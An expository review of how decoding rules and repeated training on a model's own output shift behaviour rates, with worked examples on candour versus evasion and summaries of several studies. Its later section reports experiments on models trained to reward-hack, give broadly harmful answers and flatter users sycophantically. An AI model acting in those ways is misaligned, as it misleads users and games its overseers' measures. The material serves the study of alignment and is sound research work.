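Some priors pull towards extremes instead. In another task, Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to imagine another 100 flips of the same coin. They then used the share of heads it reported to generate the next ten flips. In each chain, the share drifted towards zero or one, much as it does in experiments with people. A learner with a similar prior about its own candour would tend to become nearly always candid or nearly always evasive. GPT-4's expectations about coins are not evidence that it has such a prior about its candour.

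All this assumes that every round starts from the same prior, as restart training is meant to ensure. Under continual training, each learner's prior is the previous learner's posterior. An exact Bayesian learner trained this way does not drift on average under full sampling, because its predicted rate for the next answer equals the rate at which it generates answers, so its samples match its prediction on average.

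Two studies found drift under continual training, but neither tests this prediction. Roe and colleagues trained on preferences, and Proskurina and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.9.

### A theorem about bias amplification

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models and reaches a stronger conclusion than convergence to the prior. The paper divides each round into three phases. A new model learns from its predecessor's data, a task or filter rules out some hypotheses, and the model then generates data from the most probable hypothesis left. According to their theorem, after enough rounds all the probability gathers on a single hypothesis, which has the highest prior probability, at least locally, among those that pass the filter.

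Ren and colleagues prove this by treating the chain as a form of expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for fitting models with hidden variables. The main idea fits into a few lines. Suppose each data set has m items, and is large enough for averages over it to match what the predecessor's hypothesis h would produce in expectation. The MAP learner then picks the hypothesis h′ that maximises

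(1/m) log P(h′) − D(h, h′),

where D(h, h′), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse h′ predicts data from h than h itself does. It is zero if h′ = h and never negative. Keeping h is always possible and scores (1/m) log P(h). Whatever the learner picks must score at least as well, so

log P(h′) ≥ log P(h) + m D(h, h′).

The prior probability of the chosen hypothesis can never fall from one round to the next.

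The same inequality limits the theorem. A learner moves only if the gain in the log of the prior is at least m times D. For the two dispositions with 5 percent slips, D is about 2.65, while moving from evasive to candid gains only log 1.5, or 0.41. An evasive learner with perfectly representative data would therefore stay evasive for ever, although candour has the higher prior. With a single random answer per round, the chain moves but ends at 50/50 rather than on one hypothesis. Amplification of bias depends on the MAP choice, on plentiful data, and on there being a better hypothesis close enough to move to, so Ren and colleagues go too far in calling it inevitable as long as a model keeps learning from its own samples.

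The theorem assumes a shared prior, exact Bayesian updating and a filter that either passes or rejects each hypothesis. Most real pipelines violate at least one of these assumptions. The paper acknowledges this and relies on experiments to justify using the theorem anyway.

The cleanest of these experiments gives a language model examples in which some objects switch on a light and others don't. The model states a rule for all the objects and writes new examples from it, then a fresh copy with the same weights infers a rule from those examples. With five objects there are 243 possible rules, and Ren and colleagues could read the probability of each from the model's outputs. Over the rounds, the probability concentrated on very few rules, and it concentrated faster at lower temperatures. Because the same model both chooses the rule and writes the examples, the experiment doesn't show which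 step the temperature acted through, and Ren and colleagues leave that question to later work.

The experimenters also planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made rules with the screen set to "off" more likely from the outset. The probability of these rules grew over the rounds, faster when the planted bias was stronger and usually more slowly when the examples were more informative. These results agree well with the theory. We also know that the bias caused the growth, because the experimenters had introduced it.

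In another test, Ren and colleagues started chains from eight examples that fitted both a rule with the screen off and a rule without that condition. With no filter, an older version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that explained an average of only 4.8 of the eight examples. When an outside program checked each rule against the original examples and the model revised it, the average rose to 7.7. But the share of chains that ended with the screen off also rose, from 70 to 80 percent. The check improved accuracy without reducing the bias because both kinds of rule could fit the examples. Similarly, a developer who filters answers for factual accuracy would not remove a bias toward evasive answers if candid and evasive answers were equally factual.

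The next experiment tested language models' own tendency to produce common words. Ren and colleagues had the models invent 20 acronyms at a time, each with a matching word list, using the previous 20 as examples. In chains where half of the first acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to 96 percent. It stayed at 50 percent when the experimenters passed on only acronyms that were not common words. Unfiltered chains that started with two common words in 20 reached 44 percent.

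Only their last experiment changed any weights. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B by repeatedly sampling answers, having another language model rank them for helpfulness, and applying direct preference optimization to the best and worst. Answers kept getting longer, but the growth slowed when they instructed the ranking model to prefer concise answers. These results fit the theory, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the ranking model ranked long answers higher, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the learner's prior from that of the ranking model.

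### Drift with no decoding at all

A much cleaner way to isolate the learner's own bias is to remove decoding. In self-distillation, a developer trains a model, records its predictions on the training inputs, and trains a new model of the same design with those predictions as the targets. The new model learns from the predicted values directly, without sampling, so nothing is lost by chance and there is no decoding rule.

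Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed this for regression. Their learner looks for the function with the lowest complexity penalty that still fits the targets to within a fixed tolerance. The fitted function is a weighted sum of basic patterns, some broad and some fine. Each round multiplies the weight of pattern k by

d_k / (c + d_k),

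where d_k is larger for patterns that the penalty treats as cheap, and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. The factor is always below one. If c stayed at 0.1, a cheap pattern with d = 1 would keep 91 percent of its weight each round, and a costly one with d = 0.1 would keep half. After five rounds they would have 62 percent and 3 percent left. In fact c increases as the targets shrink, so the loss speeds up.

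Eventually the targets become so small that the zero function fits them within the tolerance, and the learner returns zero in that round and every later one. Mobahi and colleagues show that this takes longer when the original targets are large compared with the tolerance, and when the penalties on different patterns are similar. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the solution collapsed after four fits. The early rounds had brought the curve closer to the true one, because the fine patterns that vanished first were mostly noise. With a tolerance of zero there would be no drift, since each model would reproduce its targets.

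In Bayesian terms, fitting with such a penalty means choosing the MAP function under a prior that peaks at the zero function. Unlike the learner with only two dispositions, this learner can always move to a slightly simpler function, so it moves steadily towards the prior's peak, as in the theorem of Ren and colleagues.

Neural networks followed a similar pattern. Mobahi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled pictures, through more than ten rounds of self-distillation. Accuracy on the original training labels fell from round to round, while accuracy on new pictures first rose and then declined. To check whether undertraining alone could explain this, they also trained networks just once and stopped them at the same training error as the distilled ones. The test accuracy was different, so undertraining alone did not explain the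 effect of repeated distillation.

Findings about small pictures may not carry over to conversations, but the mechanism gives a reason to watch the exceptions in a model's conduct more closely than the general rule. For example, a model might usually point out the flaw in a business plan but wait a day if the user has just had bad news from a hospital. If the general habit is easier to learn than the exception, the exception would fade first, whatever decoding rule the developer used.

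### How much applies to fine-tuning

The weakest step in the argument is treating gradient descent as Bayesian inference. Griffiths and Kalish mention that one can interpret gradient training of neural networks as a form of MAP estimation, and Ren and colleagues argue that in-context learning selects the single most probable hypothesis when the examples come from a similar model. Zhu and Griffiths instead treat in-context learning as sampling from a posterior. With enough data, the two descriptions imply the same result for any single round, because nearly all the posterior probability is on one hypothesis. But they imply different endpoints for the chain, so it matters which is closer to the truth for fine-tuning, and nobody has settled that.

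A fine-tuned model may also behave like an average over several hypotheses instead of committing to one. In the example with imaginary answers, a learner that generates data at its posterior average rate has the same expected path back to the prior as one that draws a rate at random from its posterior, though its separate runs vary less.

The safest conclusion to carry over seems to be that restart training pulls the model towards the biases of its starting weights, because the data have to overcome those biases again in each round. If the original model rarely shows a trait, the trait should fade unless the data are plentiful and the training thorough. This fits the finding that fine-tuned traits mostly persist or decay. Researchers have to measure how strong the pull is, and what it favours, for each behaviour, because the theory doesn't predict either.

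Guo and colleagues designed their ten-round experiment to match the theory as closely as fine-tuning permits, and started every round from the same base model. They ran it with two starting corpora, one of ordinary text and one generated from an artificially regular grammar. One measure was how closely similarity in meaning tracks similarity in sentence structure. Over the ten rounds, it fell from 0.41 to 0.31 for the ordinary text and from 0.52 to 0.33 for the regular text. The final scores were nearly the same despite the different starting corpora, as expected if the learner's prior determines the outcome.

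They also varied the temperature. The share of regular verb forms, such as "wringed" for "wrung", started at 62 percent. After ten rounds it had reached 92 percent at temperature 0.5, 87 percent at 0.8 and 81 percent at 1.0. The share rose more at lower temperatures, but the rise at 1.0 was still nearly two-thirds of the rise at 0.5.

The rise at temperature 1.0 does not cleanly separate the learner's own bias from the effect of the decoding rule. The default nucleus setting of 0.95 may have applied at every temperature, in which case the text at 1.0 was still truncated, and chance loss of rare irregular forms also pushes the result in the same direction. Guo and colleagues interpret a low temperature as a tighter bottleneck, comparable to showing each learner less data. In the theory of learners who sample from the posterior, less data only speeds up the approach to the prior, whereas a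 decoding rule that the learner does not account for can change where the chain ends up. Figures from the tenth round cannot distinguish these two effects, because Guo and colleagues estimate that the chain at temperature 0.8 needs about 17 rounds to get 95 percent of the way to its endpoint.

They measure grammar and word frequency, so their results don't show that candour or any other value would respond similarly. They concede that when fine-tuning approximates drawing from a posterior is still an open question, and they describe their framework as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

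## Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding can take a behaviour from 60 percent to 100 percent in one round, whereas drift from chance or from the learner's prior usually takes many. Suppose that when the woman with the business plan asks for feedback, every candid answer opens with "Honestly" and every evasive one with "Wonderful". If "Honestly" has a probability of 60 percent, greedy decoding picks it every time. The training data are then entirely candid, and so is a model that copies their frequencies exactly. If "Wonderful" had the 60 percent probability instead, the data and the model would both be entirely evasive.

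Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so a 51/49 probability split and a 99/1 split produce the same data. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that if a continuation is correct in 45 percent of contexts, always writing it over-represents it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common worry that generated data over-represent the majority modes of the original text and that each round compounds the last. Greedy decoding does over-represent the majority mode, but the effect doesn't always compound. In the example, candour reaches 100 percent after one round and can't rise further. The drift compounds only if something stops the first round short, such as incomplete training. If each round of training closes half the gap to the data, candour goes from 60 percent to 80, 90 and then 95.

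The result also depends on how the 60 percent is spread over prompts. A model that is always candid on 60 percent of prompts and always evasive on the rest would be candid equally often under greedy decoding and full sampling. But suppose a model is candid 90 percent of the time when the flaw is in the accounts and 30 percent of the time when the plan is a lifelong dream. With equal numbers of each prompt, its average is also 60 percent. Greedy decoding makes it always candid about the accounts and never about the dreams, so the average falls to 50. A developer who knows only the average therefore can't predict even whether greedy decoding will raise or lower it. Sampling several answers to each prompt and counting the prompts where most answers are candid gives a much better prediction, at least when a single token determines whether an answer is candid.

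### The likeliest text and the commonest behaviour

The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30 percent of the time, always in the same words. The other 70 percent of its answers are helpful and spread evenly over a hundred wordings, so each wording has a probability of 0.7 percent. The refusal is more than 40 times as probable as any single helpful answer, even though the model helps more than twice as often as it refuses. A search for the most probable text would therefore fill the training data with refusals.

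If a behaviour has share s spread evenly over w wordings, each wording has probability s/w, and the most likely text shows the behaviour with the largest s/w. The fixed refusal would remain the most likely text until its share fell below 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Greedy decoding and beam search can give opposite results here. Suppose that 60 of the helpful wordings begin with "Start", the other 40 begin with "First", and the refusal begins with "Sorry". The first-token probabilities are then 42, 28 and 30 percent. Greedy decoding picks "Start" and ends in a helpful answer. A beam search that keeps two partial texts keeps "Start" and "Sorry". Suppose six different second tokens can follow "Start", with equal probability. Each two-token opening that begins with "Start" then has a probability of 7 percent, while the refusal still has 30 percent because its wording never branches. The refusal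 remains the most probable text to the end, so beam search returns it. From the same model, greedy decoding therefore produces data with no refusals, beam search produces only refusals, and full sampling produces 30 percent refusals.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, call such texts low-entropy distractors, where entropy measures how widely probability is spread. They consider a training set in which a share ε of the examples comes from a list of ten bad outputs. If the good outputs are 20 equally likely translations of a short sentence, a perfectly trained model's most probable text is a good one as long as ε is below one third. If the good outputs are 2^100 possible abstracts for a scientific paper, ε has to be below 7.9 × 10^−30. A perfectly trained model can therefore write well nearly every time and still have a useless text as its most probable output.

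They then looked for the exact most likely answers of real models, using a search that discards a partial text once its probability falls below that of the best complete text found so far. They ran it on 1,000 instructions with LLaMA-7B, a Meta model, and with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. The most likely answer was empty for 70.7 percent of prompts with LLaMA, 16 percent with Alpaca and 7.7 percent with Guanaco. For another 46 prompts, Alpaca's most likely answer was a placeholder meaning "no output". Alpaca's most likely answer tended to be a real one when the question had a narrow answer, such as "What is C++?", and empty when the user wanted something open-ended, such as ideas for a night out. Requests for advice on a business plan are also open-ended.

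Ordinary beam search can have the same problem if the beam is wide enough. Holtzman and colleagues found that the two largest GPT-2 models stopped before generating any text when the beam held 64 or more partial texts.

Length matters for the same reason as variety, since there are more ways to write a long text than a short one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives an example using strings of the letters a and b, where the probability of length ℓ is proportional to ℓ + 2 for lengths from 0 to 10. Length 10 is the most common, at 15.6 percent, but 1,024 strings share that probability, so each gets about 0.015 percent. The empty string is the only one of length 0 and gets 2.6 percent, which makes it the most likely single string. Developers who use beam search often correct for length, but this wouldn't remove a stock answer that is as long as the good ones.

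The likeliest single answer can be evasive even when most of a model's answers are candid. A candid answer has to name a particular flaw, and there are many ways to do so, whereas praise for someone's courage varies little from plan to plan. If the 60/40 model has 200 equally likely candid wordings and 20 equally likely evasive ones, each candid text has a probability of 0.3 percent and each evasive text 2 percent, so the likeliest answer is evasive. These counts are invented but plausible, and a developer would have to measure the real ones.

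The most probable text is sometimes better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word independently has a 10 percent chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, yet the most likely story has no mistakes because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Similarly, if a model's bad conduct consists of many different occasional slips, greedy decoding or beam search could remove it from the data. Bad conduct that takes the same form each time is more worrying because these methods could preserve it.

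### Nurses, doctors and calibration

The calculations so far assume that each model trains only on its predecessor's answers. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the more realistic case where people keep adding data too. Their motivating example was models retrained on internet data. Each round adds m new examples from people and k from the latest model to a growing pool. The next model trains on the whole pool from the original starting point.

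Their example is a set of pictures of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of the women are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which are which. A classifier that always picks the most probable label would mark all of them as nurses, so the share of nurses would rise once its labels entered the pool. A classifier that samples would mark a random two thirds of them as nurses and leave the share unchanged.

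The sampling classifier is less accurate than the one that always answers "nurse". It is right in 5/9 of cases (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), or 56 percent, against 67 percent. Higher accuracy on individual pictures helps to explain why developers find the "nurse" rule attractive, even though it represents the data set as a whole less well.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the rate of a behaviour in the model's outputs is on average within δ of its rate in the training data. This must hold for any labels, because the labels change from round to round while the kind of input stays the same. If a model has learned the probabilities to within δ, sampling from it meets the condition for every behaviour, but taking its top choice is not guaranteed to.

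From this they derive a limit on drift, and the main steps are short. Let b be the gap between the rate in the training data and the rate in human data. The model can add at most δ, so the gap in its outputs is at most b + δ. If the pool holds n examples after the new ones arrive, its new gap satisfies

b′ ≤ ((n − m)/n) b + (k/n) δ.

The human examples take mb/n off the gap, and the model's examples add at most kδ/n. The two balance at b = (k/m)δ. Since the gap starts at zero, it can't pass that level. Adding the model's own error gives the limit on its outputs:

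(k/m)δ + δ = ((m + k)/m) δ.

With 1,000 human and 4,000 model-written examples per round, the multiplier is 5. A procedure with an error of one percentage point therefore keeps the expected rate within five points of the human rate, however long the loop runs. The theorem assumes that the error, δ, does not grow with the data set, which Taori and Hashimoto argue is usually true in practice but not guaranteed.

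The bound is not useful for greedy decoding. If the 60/40 choice depends on one token, δ is at least 40 points, and five times that is 200 points, which is more than a probability can change.

### Where greedy decoding settles

The resting point under greedy decoding can instead be worked out directly. Let h be the human share of each round's data, let c be the rate of candour in the human part, and let g(p) be the share of candid answers that the decoding rule draws from a model whose probability of candour is p. If each model copies the new data exactly, then

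p′ = hc + (1 − h) g(p).

Under full sampling, g(p) = p, so p′ − c = (1 − h)(p − c). With h = 0.2, each round removes a fifth of the remaining gap between p and the human rate c, and about a tenth of the original gap is left after ten rounds.

Under greedy decoding, g(p) is 1 whenever p is above one half. With c at 0.6 and h at 0.2,

p′ = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92.

The model settles at 92 percent candour after one round. A user would then see candour in 92 percent of sampled answers and in all greedy ones. If the data accumulate as in Taori and Hashimoto's loop, the model approaches 92 percent more slowly, because the original examples stay in the training pool. If the pool starts with 20,000 human examples and gains 5,000 new ones per round, it would be about 84 percent candid after 13 rounds.

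Candour also has a second stable level. If the model starts out candid less than half the time, greedy decoding produces only evasive answers. Candour then settles at hc, or 12 percent, even though the people who supply a fifth of the data are candid 60 percent of the time.

| Human share of each round's data | Model starts above 50% candid | Model starts below 50% candid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
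| 5% | 98% | 3% |
| 20% | 92% | 12% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 80% | 68% | 48% |
| 90% | 64% | 64% |

Human data pull the model back across the midpoint only when hc exceeds one half, which here requires a human share above 83 percent. Below that share, a small initial difference, such as 49 versus 51 percent, permanently determines where the model ends up. Human data reliably preserve the human rate under full sampling, but under greedy decoding they only limit how far the model drifts from it.

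The same equation gives the bound. If the decoding rule adds a constant error e, so that g(p) = p + e, the outputs settle at e/h above the human rate, where 1/h = (m + k)/m.

### From pictures to thirteen rounds of GPT-2

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the theory on two image classifiers. Both took the most probable label, but the results were very different. In a collection of small pictures, half of them dogs, the share labelled "dog" rose over 90 rounds by only 0.8 points with 80 percent model-labelled data, and by 0.3 points with 50 percent. The other collection contained photographs of everyday activities. In activities where about 70 percent of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90 percent of them female. After 16 rounds, this figure was 97 percent with 80 percent model-labelled data, and 95 percent with 50 percent. In activities where men were the majority, the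 share labelled male increased.

A dog is usually easy to recognise in a picture, so the top choice is usually right and adds little bias. When the picture is more ambiguous, the top choice defaults to the majority label. In the experiment, bias also grew in opposite directions for different activities, which an average over all activities could have hidden.

The language experiment used about 100,000 sentences from the web, chosen to cover a range of toxicity and each cut in two. GPT-2 small was trained to complete the first half in at most 20 tokens. The training set began with 20,000 human-written examples, and each round added 1,000 more human-written examples and 4,000 completions by the latest model. Training restarted from the original GPT-2 weights every round. One series of models generated its completions by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and the other used beam search, keeping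 ten partial texts at each step.

They tracked two rates over 13 rounds. One was the number of quotation marks per text, a crude sign of repetition because broken completions often ended in strings of them. It rose from 0.4 to 0.6 under nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 under beam search. Much of the difference therefore existed before the loop began, but the loop more than doubled the beam-search figure, even though about 39 percent of the final pool was human-written.

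Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely, so a completion that has started a string of quotation marks tends to continue it. Training on such completions would make the next model more likely to start one, which could explain the growth.

The rise was larger than the calculated bound. This doesn't refute the theorem, because Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and the true δ is the worst error over all the data sets the loop might produce. But a developer using beam search can't measure calibration once, at the start, and rely on the result.

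Taori and Hashimoto also measured toxicity, the share of completions that an automatic classifier rated as more likely toxic than not. It started at 14.5 percent and stayed there under nucleus sampling, but fell to 11.5 percent under beam search. In the data set, 23 percent of sentences were toxic, so the first models were already less toxic than their training data, and beam search lowered the rate further. Drift towards the majority can thus look like an improvement when the majority is harmless. Taori and Hashimoto think the rate would have fallen more if later models, which had more data, had not matched the human rate better. Some of the fall may also come from the broken completions, since a classifier is unlikely to rate a row of quotation marks as toxic.

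Nucleus sampling was not well calibrated for toxicity either. Its toxicity rate stayed about 8.5 points below the human rate. The theorem's bound is five times that gap, which allows almost any outcome, so it does not guarantee the stability observed in the experiment.

### Why overfitting helped

Taori and Hashimoto also tried to stabilise beam search by training GPT-2 until it had largely memorised its training text. They used five times as many passes over the data and ten times the learning rate, and the first model's training loss fell from 3.5 to 0.4. After 13 rounds of beam search, the completions had an average of 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, close to the 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The increase over the loop was 1.4-fold instead of 2.3-fold.

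Taori and Hashimoto got the idea from Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture of distributional generalisation, which concerns classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. A classifier that has memorised the label of every healthcare worker in its training data, including the arbitrary labels, gives a new picture roughly the label of the memorised picture it most resembles. Two thirds of the memorised pictures are labelled "nurse", so about two thirds of new pictures get that label, even though the classifier always takes its top choice. The variety comes from the inputs instead of from a random draw. An overfitted language model could behave like a sampler in the same way, with its top choice changing from prompt to prompt. Taori and Hashimoto note that nobody had shown the conjecture to hold for language models, so their result is some evidence for this explanation but doesn't settle it.

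The method raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-token sequences in its completions came straight from the training data, compared with 11 percent for ordinary beam search and 2 percent for nucleus sampling. The same news agency's copyright line also appeared after unrelated prompts. With the 60/40 model, the method might well keep candour at 60 percent, but whether a user got a candid answer would depend on chance resemblances between their question and the memorised ones.

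Later work on larger models makes the remedy look more plausible. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to near-zero loss on a very small set of texts. Over long passages, greedy decoding from these models gave more varied text than nucleus sampling, and people preferred it. The models' probabilities were extremely concentrated, as they would be at a low temperature, but *Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports that the training had changed the order of the tokens, moving repetitive candidates down and more varied ones to the top. This fits the greedy decoding results, because lowering the temperature doesn't change the top token and so can't change greedy text. A training method that reorders tokens could also change which behaviour greedy decoding produces, but neither paper's main results concern that.

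### What translation researchers already knew

Machine translation researchers have long used beam search, and they have often trained one model on another's output. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) set out to build small, fast translation models. They had a large teacher model translate English training sentences into German by beam search, keeping the highest-scoring of five candidates, and trained a smaller student model on those translations.

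A student model trained on human translations assigned its own greedy translation an average probability of 0.9 percent. When the student trained on the teacher's beam search output instead, that average was 16.9 percent. Its perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so it had become much worse at predicting what people write. Another student learned from the same teacher's full token probabilities along with the human text. Its greedy translation had a probability of 1.0 percent, and its perplexity was 8.0. Because the teacher was the same, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the decoding rule, and probability became concentrated only in the student trained on beam search output.

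Kim and Rush intended this narrowing. They suggest that a small model does better if it doesn't waste capacity on the whole range of possible translations. Their results support this, with the student's greedy output improving from 14.7 to 18.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. According to *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the field, their approach remains one of the two main ones of its type. Losing the alternatives is acceptable when a sentence has a more or less settled meaning, but the same reasoning doesn't apply when the alternatives are ways of treating a person.

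*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared the pronouns that sampling and beam search produced in German-to-English translation. Where the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35 percent of the time and beam search 4 percent. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 percent. Beam search often replaced a female pronoun with a male one but never did the reverse.

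One weakness of this comparison is that Roberts and colleagues trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data, so that both systems would have the same BLEU score of 16.2. A model with so little training may simply have learned less about who is female. But they also compared decoding rules on fully trained models, and lower temperatures and beam search still moved the pronouns towards the more common gender. In translation from English into German, that was the female one. The German "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you", so it is very common in the training text, and beam search produced even more of it. Lower temperatures and beam search therefore exaggerate whichever form is more probable given the sentence, whether it is male or female.

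Neither study repeated the cycle of generating text and training on it. Roberts and colleagues decoded once and didn't train on the output, while Kim and Rush trained a student on beam-search output once. Together, the studies still cover both steps of a round, generation and training. Beam search shifts the frequencies in the text, and a student trained on beam-search text concentrates its probability on fewer outputs.

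### Tests on newer models

Aboulalaâ reports that developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. It is still used for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, where the input mostly determines the output. Greedy decoding is still an option for generating training data because it takes little compute and is repeatable.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) ran the most direct test on recent models. They began with models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Some exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking), some gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow one, such as risky financial advice (emergent misalignment), and some confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems (sycophancy). As a control for other methods, they had each model write one greedy answer per prompt and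 trained it on those answers. They did this with four models of seven to nine billion parameters and five random seeds, for 20 runs per trait.

On average, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. By the reasoning in the 60/40 example, these traits should have grown if they were in the majority. The fall in sycophancy is the most surprising, because a fixed script ought to do well when decoding favours probable text. Africa and Mani describe the sycophantic answers as following a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. Sycophancy also had room to grow, since one method in which the model revised its own greedy draft raised it by 7.8 points.

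Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss the fixed script even when that script is the most likely full text, as the example with "Start" and "Sorry" showed. The fall in reward hacking may also have little to do with greedy decoding. In a separate test on one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, training on a single sampled answer per prompt, with no selection, lowered reward hacking by about 17 points. Training on self-written answers to new prompts seems to weaken that trait regardless of the decoding method.

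The averages also don't show what happened on individual prompts. If training on greedily decoded answers made a model always sycophantic on prompts where it had usually been sycophantic, and always honest on the others, the overall rate could easily have stayed within a percentage point of where it began. Distinguishing this from no change would require sampling many answers to each prompt before and after training.

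## Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Sampling at a low temperature favours the more probable option, as greedy decoding does, but more gently, so the shift takes several rounds to build up. When a single token decides the behaviour, a short formula gives the speed. Suppose again that candid answers open with "Honestly", with probability p, and evasive ones with "Wonderful". Temperature raises both probabilities to the power 1/T, so the odds of candour in the data are

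(p/(1 − p))^(1/T).

In other words, temperature multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/T. If the next model copies the frequencies exactly, it starts from the new log-odds, and the next round multiplies them by 1/T again. After k rounds,

log-odds = (1/T^k) × starting log-odds.

The 60/40 model starts with log-odds of ln 1.5, or 0.405, in favour of candour. At T = 0.8, each round multiplies the log-odds by 1.25. After five rounds they have grown by a factor of 3.05, which raises candour to 77.5 percent. After ten rounds the factor is 9.31 and candour reaches 97.8 percent.

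| Temperature | 60% option after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | 1% option after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.01% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.8 | 62.4% | 77.5% | 97.8% | 0.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 66.5% | 76.2% | 0.6% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 58.4% | 54.1% | 51.6% | 2.1% | 13.6% | 32.3% |

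The first round at T = 0.8 raises candour by only 2.4 points, which a developer measuring it on 1,000 answers could easily mistake for chance. Later rounds add much more. If people write a fifth of each round's data and are candid 60 percent of the time, candour settles near 80 percent instead. It reaches that level even if the model starts out mostly evasive, which it would not do under greedy decoding.

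Temperatures above 1 push the two options towards even odds, so the rarer option becomes more likely. A harmful answer that the model gives 1 percent of the time reaches 13.6 percent after five rounds at T = 1.2. A kind answer that started at 1 percent would increase just as fast, because the effect of temperature depends only on the probabilities. With a real vocabulary, even odds would mean equal probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, and the text would become incoherent long before that point.

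### How much of the shift survives training

The formula assumes that a model copies its training data perfectly, and measured shifts are much smaller. For the verb experiment by Guo and colleagues, the formula implies that ten rounds at T = 0.8 would bring the share of regular forms to about 99 percent. The share reached 87 percent, only six points higher than at T = 1.0, where temperature has no effect. This comparison is rough because the share averages over many verbs and restart training pulls the rate back.

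Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, measured more directly how much sharpening a model absorbs. In one comparison, they trained a small student model on its own answers to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher at temperature 0.25. They then found the exponent that best turned the student's old token probabilities into its new ones. It was 1.14, whereas a student that had absorbed all the sharpening would have an exponent near 4.

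An exponent of 4 raises the likelier option in a 60/40 choice to 83.5 percent in one round, while an exponent of 1.14 raises it to 61.4 percent. Ten rounds at 1.14 would still bring it to about 82 percent. Training lasted only 300 steps of two mathematics prompts each, so a longer run might well have absorbed more.

### Behaviour spread over many tokens

A behaviour rarely depends on a single token, so four models that are each candid 60 percent of the time can respond quite differently to the same temperature.

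In the first model, the opening word determines whether the answer is candid, as above. In the second, the model could slip into flattery at three places, and the answer is candid only if it avoids flattery at all three, which it has an 84 percent chance of doing at each. In the third, the model has three chances to mention the flaw, each with a probability of 26 percent, and one mention is enough to make the answer candid. In the fourth, candid answers have six possible openings with a probability of 10 percent each, while evasive answers share a single opening with a probability of 40 percent.

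| What makes the answer candid | Start | After 1 round at T = 0.8 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One opening word | 60% | 62.4% | 77.5% | 97.8% |
| Resisting flattery at three places | 60% | 70.8% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| Mentioning the flaw at any of three places | 60% | 51.9% | 11.9% | 0.02% |
| Any of six openings, against one evasive opening | 60% | 51.5% | 8.0% | under 0.01% |

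A low temperature favours the likelier option at each step. At each point where the third model could mention the flaw, it is more likely to leave it out, so lowering the temperature makes it mention the flaw less often. In the fourth model, most answers are candid, but "Wonderful" is the most probable opening, so a low temperature favours that opening. As with greedy decoding, the overall rate doesn't show which way the behaviour will shift.

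Averaging over different kinds of prompts can also hide the movement. The earlier model is candid 90 percent of the time about flawed accounts and 30 percent of the time about lifelong dreams. If one token decides each answer, a round at T = 0.8 moves these rates to 94 and 26 percent, but the average only falls from 60 to 59.9 percent. After five rounds the average is about 53 percent, and the model is almost always candid about accounts and almost never about dreams.

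### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

It is tempting to think of low temperature as favouring the most probable answers. It actually favours the most probable next tokens, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two are different. They compare temperature with a rule that raises the probability of each complete text to a power α and then rescales. Set α = 1/T, and consider the weight that each rule gives to a possible next token:

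temperature: (sum of the probabilities of all texts that continue from it)^α

whole-text sharpening: sum of (probability of each such text)^α

The first formula adds up the probabilities of a token's possible continuations before applying the power, so the number of continuations doesn't matter. The second applies the power before adding, so it favors a token with one probable continuation over an equally probable token whose probability is spread over many. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to rescaling, which temperature does at every token and whole-text sharpening does only once, over complete texts. According to *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026), the two rules agree on the next token only if the powered probabilities of the continuations add up to the same total for every possible choice of token.

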